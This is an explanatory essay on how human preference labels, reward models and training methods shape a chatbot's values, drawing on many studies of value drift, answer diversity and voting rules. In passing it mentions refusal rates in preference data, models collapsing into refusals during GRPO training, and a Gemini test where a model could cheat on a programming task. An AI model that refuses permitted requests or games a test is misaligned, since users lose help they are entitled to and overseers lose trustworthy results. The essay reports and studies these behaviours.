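The letters s, n and o are the probabilities that an answer supports, is neutral on or opposes the issue, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark the chosen and rejected answers. If one answer is certain to support immigration and the other is certain to oppose it, the gap is about 1.41, the maximum. If the probabilities are 90%, 10% and 0% for one answer and 80%, 20% and 0% for the other, the gap is 0.14. Most pairs in both standard collections had small gaps and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

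The Bradley–Terry formula explains why such pairs carry little information about values, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a part for stance and a part for style, with weights a and b:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = a × (difference in stance) + b × (difference in style)

If both answers tell the user to take the job abroad and one is warmer, the difference in stance is zero, so a drops out and the labeller's choice can only change b. Labellers in Seoul and Oslo could disagree completely about duty to parents, and a thousand such pairs would not reveal it. The labels could still teach the model how warm to be, which is also a cultural matter.

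In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and tested which ones predicted people's choices after controlling for answer length. In PRISM, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question.

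PRISM's participants chose answers that gave substantive information about abortion 11 percentage points more often than answers that did not. A neutral, formal tone raised an answer's win rate by 9 points. Stating a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points, but declining to give an opinion on a controversial subject lowered it by 14. A chatbot trained on these choices would probably learn to discuss abortion informatively and calmly, and learn much less about which side to take.

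Different collections of labels can also reward opposite behaviour. Labellers for HH-RLHF preferred refusals over answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Developers often mix such collections, so one group's labels may partly cancel out what another's teach about offence and harm.

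### What audits find in Anthropic's labels

Two audits of HH-RLHF are often relevant to claims about its values, but measure different things. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues sorted 6,501 examples into seven categories, such as "information seeking" and "justice and rights", then trained a classifier to sort the rest. Knowledge and information dominated, with "wisdom and knowledge" accounting for 33.8% of chosen answers and 33.7% of rejected ones. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each.

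These nearly identical shares are weak evidence of a small value gap, because the method almost guarantees them. The classifier read at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of a text that included both the conversation and the answer, and the chosen and rejected versions share most of that conversation. Many of the categories also describe the request more than the reply. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking whatever the chatbot answers. The audit is better evidence that few of the conversations concern justice or wellbeing, which limits what labellers could teach about either.

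*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers more directly, using GPT-4 Turbo to rate every answer in 160,800 pairs on 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. In 73% of pairs, the two answers got the same ratings on those two features. The ratings were yes or no, so two answers could both count as harmless even if one was far more tactful. The true share of pairs with no difference is therefore probably lower.

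Labels can still reverse a reward model's preference when enough pairs differ in the relevant quality. Revel and colleagues compared a small OpenAssistant model trained only on other datasets with a version also trained on HH-RLHF. With other features equal, the first version scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the second scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

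The reward model agreed with the labellers' choices on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. It disagreed on the other 26%, including 8% on which the earlier version had agreed. GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the reward model on these pairs. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the labeller, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labeller only 34% of the time. Some of these labels may be mistakes and others may reflect a view of harm that the two models' choices don't reflect, but the data can't show which are which.

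### What happens when the answers clearly disagree

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the drift was small because the paired answers expressed similar values. They had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, so that the values in each pair differed widely. One version of the data always marked the supporting answer as chosen, and the other always marked it as rejected.

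The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed, in percentage points, averaged across the study's results for the 11 topics.

| SFT model and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat, supporting | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat, opposing | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat, supporting | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat, opposing | 1 | 23 | 0 |
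| Llama 3B after Alpaca, supporting | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama 3B after Alpaca, opposing | 36 | 27 | 2 |

With PPO, the chatbot learns only from answers it writes itself. If it almost never opposes immigration, PPO has few opposing answers to reinforce. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drift mainly to the KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to its SFT version, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes.

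But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca-trained model moved 36 points towards opposing under PPO. Models trained on WildChat often stay neutral, while those trained on Alpaca more readily take a side, which may give PPO more varied answers to train on. However, the Alpaca result needs checking, because the study reports exactly the same drifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca training, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

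DPO trains on written pairs, so the chatbot doesn't have to produce the preferred stance itself. It changes probabilities relative to the SFT model, so its effect depends on how often that model already took the stance. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a stance by 20. A stance the model took 40% of the time would rise to 93%, while one it took 2% of the time would rise to only 29%.

This fits the researchers' conclusion that DPO amplifies stances a model already tends to take and only partly instils unfamiliar ones. Qwen's averages also fit that conclusion, but Llama's do not, as they moved slightly further towards opposing than towards supporting. On abortion, the Llama model's probability of opposing rose by 90 points. Where support is already common, it has less room to rise, which may explain some of the difference. Bhatia and colleagues also report less drift with a smaller β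 in DPO, which is odd because a smaller β in the usual formula lets the model move further.

SimPO leaves out the SFT model and compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin, γ:

loss = −log σ(β × (average for chosen − average for rejected) − γ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Bhatia and colleagues set β at 2 and γ at 0.5. If the chosen answer leads by 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 and the pair pushes the model with about 38% of its maximum force. When the lead reaches 2, the force drops to about 3%. The researchers argue that SimPO therefore stops soon after it has separated the two answers, even if the model's own answers have hardly changed.

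Some of the contrast between methods may come from their settings. Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended values for each method, so DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times as high as PPO's or SimPO's. They would need to run each method at several learning rates to find out how much the algorithms themselves matter. Still, the DPO results are good evidence that preference labels can override SFT when the answers conflict.

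### "Freedom" and "Love"

Labels also have to counteract preferences a model acquired before SFT. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model has leanings before it is trained on any labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

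In earlier work, some of the same researchers used reward models to score every item in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Versions of "Love" scored highest with a reward model built on Gemma, and versions of "Freedom" scored highest with one built on Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

In the new study, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They compared words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with words for communion, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion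 words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The underlying language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, and so did their pretrained versions, before any SFT or preference training. This is fairly strong evidence that the difference began in pretraining. So earlier training can affect RLHF both through the reward model's scores and through the KL penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

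Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the underlying language model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models built on a small Llama and a small Gemma narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap was smaller with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow it substantially.

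That is a lot of labelling for a small project, but the public collection that supplied these pairs contains about 850,000. More labels may not always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the Llama one when trained on the most data. Two models trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 pairs also remained far apart. Their training method is designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the model's preferences as well.

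Ranking single words is quite different from ranking advice. A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "family" might still favour a reply that takes the parents' wishes seriously. The experiment would be a better test of cultural values if it scored pairs of full answers to questions like the one about the job offer abroad.

### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in how models balance honesty and tact. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model sees the expert's private rating, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices to a formula from research on human politeness:

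total utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

The weights estimate how much the speaker cares about conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and seeming honest or kind. Murthy and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations.

Training on HH-RLHF led the models to give more weight to kindness, and training on UltraFeedback led them to give more weight to information. But Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did in every combination, and the two models did not converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. The labels therefore affected emotional tone but did not remove the difference between the starting models.

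Developers had already tuned these starting models to follow instructions, so some of the persistent difference may come from earlier labels rather than from pretraining. The PPO runs are also a weak test of the two collections, because they all used the same outside reward model, which was trained on parts of both.

### Evidence from Gemini

Most of this evidence comes from small models, but Google DeepMind's 2026 research update *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* covers two commercial ones. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the finished products. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task where a model could cheat. Automated graders also checked the models' replies to 50,000 real user prompts.

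The SFT-only models scored much like the finished ones, which surprised the team. Removing the later stages, including reinforcement learning, should have made a large difference if those stages were responsible for most of these behaviours. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, and none of the tests measured cultural values.

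Developers can't rely on removing unwanted values by deleting examples of them from the SFT data. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples of an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. One of the traits it examined was negative emotion, so the problem extends to a chatbot's emotional tone.

### When labels do change a model's values

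The experiments in which preference training clearly shifted values used pairs of very different answers. The answers that Ali and colleagues showed their participants ranged from abusive to empathetic, and the mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested set one group's survey answers against another's. In both cases, choosing an answer meant choosing one value over another. Such choices are much rarer in standard collections, so replacing their labellers would probably change a chatbot's manner more than its moral outlook.

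The different results after WildChat and Alpaca suggest that the starting model matters too. A developer who wants a chatbot to take family duty more seriously would therefore do well to include that outlook in the SFT examples, then collect preferences between answers that disagree about it. Asking new labellers to judge the old pairs would be less promising, because those answers may not differ on family duty.

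It is harder to say how much labelling a frontier chatbot would need. The models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and usually learned from one public preference dataset at a time. Large developers use private data, repeat some training stages and combine several kinds of reinforcement learning. Their SFT examples may also include answers from models that had already learned from human preferences, which makes the effects of SFT and labels harder to separate.

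Labels could count for more or less in larger models. Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size. This is a reason not to assume that larger models lose such leanings, but the researchers did not train large reward models to see how many labels would change them. A developer could test the effect of each training stage fairly directly by saving copies of a frontier model after pretraining, SFT and preference training, and asking each copy for the same advice on family, religion and manners.

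## How do the answers on offer limit what labellers can express?

Labellers can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of users who want comfort that draws on their faith and another who want a secular reply about healing taking time. If all four candidate answers are secular, both groups have to pick a secular one. Their labels will show which secular answer they liked best, but not that some of them wanted a religious one, and recruiting more religious labellers won't change this.

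Zhang and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, argue that this happens routinely because different chatbots express much the same values. They compared people's choices with models' answers, tested how the candidate answers affect training, and then collected a large dataset designed to avoid the problem.

### What people choose and what models write

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model for answers reflecting contrasting values, then picked one for each end of a value axis and a balanced one in between. About 70% of the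 prompts used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest dealt with individualism or gender roles.

Each participant's score was the average of their choices, with a traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1. The other axis ran from survival (0) to self-expression (1). The main results leave out every choice of the default answer. The spread of scores looked much the same in all five countries. Most people scored near the middle, but many leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The two axes separate nations well on questions about God or abortion, but they did little to separate them on everyday requests.

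The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular and self-expressive. To compare them with people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

Models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model produced an English answer that emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity, and a Hindi answer that emphasised free access, accuracy and saved time. GPT-4o judged sample answers about as accurately in Hindi as in English, so its misreadings probably don't explain the shift.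 Some of the shift may come from weaker models writing plainer Hindi. Even so, labellers who see only English answers may miss some of the variety that models can produce.

The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks. A person who picked the balanced answer scored 0.5, while a model whose answer was only slightly more secular than balanced scored 1. This pushes the models' scores towards the extremes.

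People's scores also rest on very few choices. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, or roughly seven per axis if the prompts were evenly split. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per axis. If all Americans had identical tastes and were equally likely to pick any of the three remaining answers, three choices each would still put 37% of them on the traditional side, 37% on the secular side and 26% exactly in the middle. Some of the apparent variety is therefore probably due to chance. The researchers could check this by testing whether people who chose traditional answers to half of their prompts also did so for the other half.

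The default answer's popularity also complicates the argument. Participants chose it 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% by chance. They may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values. When the researchers included these choices, participants' scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. The survey is good evidence that many people will choose a traditional answer when they see one, but weaker evidence of how many consistently want one.

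### Why more randomness rarely adds new values

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running the same prompt several times. A setting called temperature controls how random the wording is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, and at 1 it draws words according to their probabilities. Repeated runs can change an answer's phrasing without changing its outlook. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers from GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures up to 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed.

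Averaged over the models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-minded answer 30% of the time. If every answer has the same chance, p, of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Coverage of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 answers per prompt to reach 60% coverage, and few labellers would read that many carefully. The developer would need even more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

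Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular first answer makes another secular one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, without reducing coverage of the other two values. The instruction didn't mention any of these four values. GPT-4o now offered the procrastinating user a friendly chat, a talk about the task, a suggestion to work for just five minutes, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

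So the models could write such answers but rarely did so by default. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related failure. Models are better at describing how opinions are distributed than at reproducing that distribution when each answer comes from a separate call. The paper attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

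Researchers still disagree about how alike models' answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give remarkably similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They did not find the two clusters that the earlier study had reported in models' metaphors about time. They also concluded that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some similarity remained. Prompting reliably made the answers more diverse, which supports Zhang and colleagues' remedy.

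The criticism applies less to Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, because they compared each model's answer with a balanced answer to the same prompt. But they recorded only which side of the balanced answer the model's answer fell on, so two models could both count as secular and still give quite different advice.

### Testing the answers in training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether varied answers help a model learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B answered each prompt four separate times. The second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four varied answers to each prompt together.

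GPT-4o acted as the labeller, choosing whichever answer best expressed a target value. The researchers then tried to move two Llama models towards that value using SFT, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, or no training but ten chosen answers in the prompt. GPT-4o also compared each resulting model's answers with the original model's, and a win rate of 50% means no overall shift. The table shows the results for the larger Llama model after SFT and DPO.

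| Target value | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

When all four answers on offer are equally secular, they don't differ in that value, so GPT-4o's choice among them is more or less random. Asking one model for a varied set of answers was more useful than having 21 models answer separately.

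With varied answers, most win rates after training were between 70% and 90%. Win rates for secular-rational values were lower, at 55–70%, probably because the original models were already secular. Putting examples in the prompt worked poorly for survival values, with win rates of 43% and 53%.

The GRPO results need more caution. Models trained on separate answers tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a stronger KL penalty, which may itself have lowered their win rates. But the gap remained in a comparison with equal penalties, in which the smaller Llama model was trained towards traditional values. Its win rate was 83% with varied answers and 51% with Llama's separate ones.

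GPT-4o stood in for human labellers in this test. Its choices scored 86% against the researchers' own labels on the traditional–secular axis and 78% on the other axis. Using it both to label and to grade was reasonable, since the aim was to compare sets of answers and its errors affected all of them. But GPT-4o based each choice on a single value. Real labellers also care about accuracy, helpfulness and length, so a chatbot would probably learn a value more slowly from their choices among the same answers.

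### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries. Labellers were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. At each of two to four turns, they chose among four answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. All four answers were varied except in the first turn, when one was the model's default.

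| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | Over 100 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per labeller | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least ten labellers | None | None | 2,582 |
| Written explanations | None | For conversations | For 44% of comparisons |

The 2,582 shared prompts are especially useful, because they show how people disagree about the same answers, which PRISM's separate conversations cannot.

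The labellers are still not a cross-section of their countries. They had to read instructions and explain their choices in English, which excluded anyone who spoke only Hindi or Portuguese. About 82% of the Indian labellers had completed post-secondary education, 74% were under 35 and 69% were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity are closer to those of the target population, but they could not balance education.

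The choice of prompts also limits the dataset. Labellers wrote many of their own prompts, but Llama generated the shared ones under instructions to avoid politics, human rights, and physical, mental or emotional health. Those instructions might well have excluded the message about a loss. The dataset therefore lacks some of the subjects on which a shared set of answers would reveal most about values, unless labellers raised them themselves.

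### Who decides what counts as diverse?

Asking for "diverse values" leaves the choice of values to the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on only two axes, and they acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem. GPT-4o's four replies to the procrastinating user differ mainly in their attitude to work. None mentions duty to family or colleagues, which some labellers might have thought more important.

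Movva and colleagues examined the English part of Community Alignment with the same method they used on PRISM. Labellers for both datasets were asked to discuss something that reflected their values. But Community Alignment's answers differed more in substance than PRISM's, for example in whether they discussed social justice or gave practical steps. This suggests that Community Alignment's new method of producing answers gives labellers a more meaningful choice.

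But some of the added variety did not help answer the prompts. Emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though more labellers leaned left than right in all five countries. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give low scores to environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

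Whether an answer used lists or paragraphs divided labellers more than any moral feature did. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Preferences also varied by country on some values, including whether an answer promoted cautious, traditional choices that respect authority.

Answers that differ in one respect may not differ in another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the dataset to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two answers were equally agreeable to the user in 64.5% of 138 American comparisons involving religious or value-based claims. Choices between such answers reveal little about how much agreement people want. Other researchers use the dataset to study differences between people. *MixDPO* (2026), for example, uses it alongside PRISM, with HH-RLHF as a more uniform comparison.

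In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) criticise Community Alignment for covering few non-Western countries and for recording preferences between generic answers instead of isolating values. They took responses to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart from 100 people in each of 20 countries. They then used language models to turn each person's responses into everyday scenarios, each with one answer that fitted the person's views and one that opposed them, which produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

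The researchers used DPO to train a small Llama model on each dataset, then compared its answers with national profiles from GLOBE, a study of managers' values. Training on Community Alignment moved the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's. Training on PLURAL reduced the error for India by 27.7%. When Indian evaluators compared the two models, they judged the PLURAL model's answers more typical of their country's values 62% of the time. Brazilian evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answers 52% of the time, which does not show a clear preference.

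This test favours PLURAL somewhat, because the test measures national averages, while Community Alignment records what individuals like for themselves. PLURAL also relies on language models to write both answers, so although the survey determines which side a person takes, a model has to infer how someone on that side would want a chatbot to reply. Contrasting answers were also not enough to keep countries distinct. After DPO, models trained for different countries preserved only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, compared with 30% after SFT.

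Even when the answers on offer are well chosen, having to pick one can prevent labellers from expressing conflicting priorities. A labeller torn between a parent's wishes and a job abroad, for example, can't record that conflict by picking one answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine such conflicts. In the model, forcing people to choose can distort what their answers reveal, while letting them report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

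Labellers could also write what is missing. In a pilot for their survey, Zhang and colleagues showed sets of answers to about 200 people per country and invited them to describe a better one if none met their expectations. Writing takes longer than clicking, and the researchers have to interpret the replies, but it would let a bereaved labeller ask for a prayer when none of the answers included one.

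## What happens to minority views when labels are combined?

When labellers disagree, training has to combine their choices into one signal. With standard RLHF, if 60% of labellers prefer an answer, the chatbot can end up giving that answer almost every time. Some methods protect minorities better, but they either need more information about people or give small groups more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

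### From 60% of labels to 98% of answers

Take the user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best when it predicts a 60% chance for the secular answer, which fixes the difference between the two scores:

reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

At this point the minority has lost nothing, because the gap records exactly how the labellers split. Preference optimisation then shifts the starting model's odds of giving the secular answer, and shifts them further when the penalty, β, is weaker:

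new odds = starting odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With equal starting odds and β at 1, the chatbot gives the secular answer 60% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the exponent to 10 and the odds to 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the secular answer 98% of the time. The table shows the tuned chatbot's share of secular answers for three starting models.

| Secular share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
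|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 87% |

The labels are the same in every row, so how much of the minority's view remains depends on a technical setting and the starting model's tendencies. The bottom row shows that the majority can lose out too. But the middle row is more realistic, because chatbots' default answers are mostly secular.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and traces it to the penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the penalty both keeps the chatbot close to its starting model and keeps its answers varied, and proposes setting the weight of each effect separately. In the middle row, a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on closeness would produce 65% secular answers, near the labellers'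 60%.

A chatbot that matches the labellers' split can, however, satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of both labellers and users prefer a secular answer and 40% prefer a prayer. If the chatbot picks at random in that ratio, 52% of users get the kind of answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the secular answer, 60% do. Picking at random keeps the minority's view visible, but it also gives many religious users a secular reply and many secular users a prayer.

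### The voting rule inside a reward model

With three or more answers, the winner is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers as a Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

Suppose answer A is purely secular, B gives the same advice and offers a prayer, and C is purely religious. Of the labellers, 55% rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

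| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats each rival 55 to 45, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Training adjusts each answer's score until the average win rate the model predicts for it equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual averages.

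The rule helps the minority here, since B is its first choice. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that a Borda count tends to favour compromises over polarising answers, and that critics think it rewards bland answers.

The result also depends on which answers the labellers see. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B 55 to 45. A would also overtake B if the candidate answers included nine near-copies of A, which language models readily produce. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody has to decide what counts as a close resemblance, and a developer might see a Muslim prayer and a Christian one as duplicates when a mourner would not.

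Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This changes the rule again, even though it looks like just a way to clean up noisy labels. Answers then rank by how many rivals they beat, so A wins instead of the compromise, although 45% of labellers like A least.

The Borda result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can score every answer independently. Real reward models must generalise from features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees which is better.

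### The case for choosing the rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining feedback, drawing on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options: four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

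| Rule | How it decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | C |
| Instant run-off | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then recounts | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and, if the results form a circle, ignores the narrowest win | B |

All three rules are well-known voting methods, and they pick three different winners from the same votes. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but argues from it that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

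Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank the answers to each prompt and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict individual people's ratings, and the developer could combine its predictions for a sample of everyone the chatbot affects. This would keep the make-up of the labelling workforce from determining the result, if the predictions were accurate for people unlike the labellers.

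Openness has drawbacks. A jury costs more than the single labeller that OpenAI usually used, and people who know the rule for combining ratings can exploit it. Suppose two labellers rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the dissenter can give it a 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to what they want. Using the median removes this incentive because the result is 6 either way, but then the dissenter has no effect.

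### What a choice leaves out

A comparison doesn't record how much the labeller cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

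Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a training method can lose in this way:

distortion = best possible average satisfaction / average satisfaction achieved

In the worst case, a distortion of 1 means that people are as satisfied as they could be, and 2 means that they are half as satisfied. Distortion depends on s, which measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. If someone values one answer at 1 and another at 0, an s of 5 means they pick the first 99% of the time.

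Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value a prayer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value the prayer at 0 and the other answers at 0.1. With s at 5, the majority choose another answer over the prayer only 62% of the time, and the prayer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons overall. The labels therefore make all the answers look equally good, even though the prayer's average value is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

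Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per labeller and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This limit is about 1.1 when s is 1 and 2.5 when s is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method uses no reward model and looks for a chatbot whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any other chatbot's. The guarantees for RLHF and DPO are roughly twice as bad or more when s is large. Their distortion can grow exponentially with s if the mix of answers the labellers compared is very different from what the starting model writes.

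A good average does not protect a minority. In the example with answers A, B and C, A wins every comparison, so Nash learning without a penalty would always give A, even though it is the last choice of 45% of labellers. These figures are also limits for the worst possible population, not estimates of what real chatbots lose.

Asking each labeller more than one question would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between strong opposing preferences, while two per person can, under certain assumptions. Labellers usually judge many pairs anyway, so a developer would mainly need to record who made which choice.

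### A diverse pool reduced to one answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss of information in Malaysia. Their 20 participants included Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians and members of indigenous groups from Sabah and Sarawak. For each of 107 prompts on local subjects, three people judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each supported by two or more of the three people. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. Answers from one of the three positions had majority support on 73 prompts but were the most accepted on only 14.

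The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A rule that selects only one answer would keep 1957 and drop 1963, which matters a great deal in Sabah and Sarawak. In another case, the winning answer gave practical advice about a village proverb, and the discarded one explained that the proverb was a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

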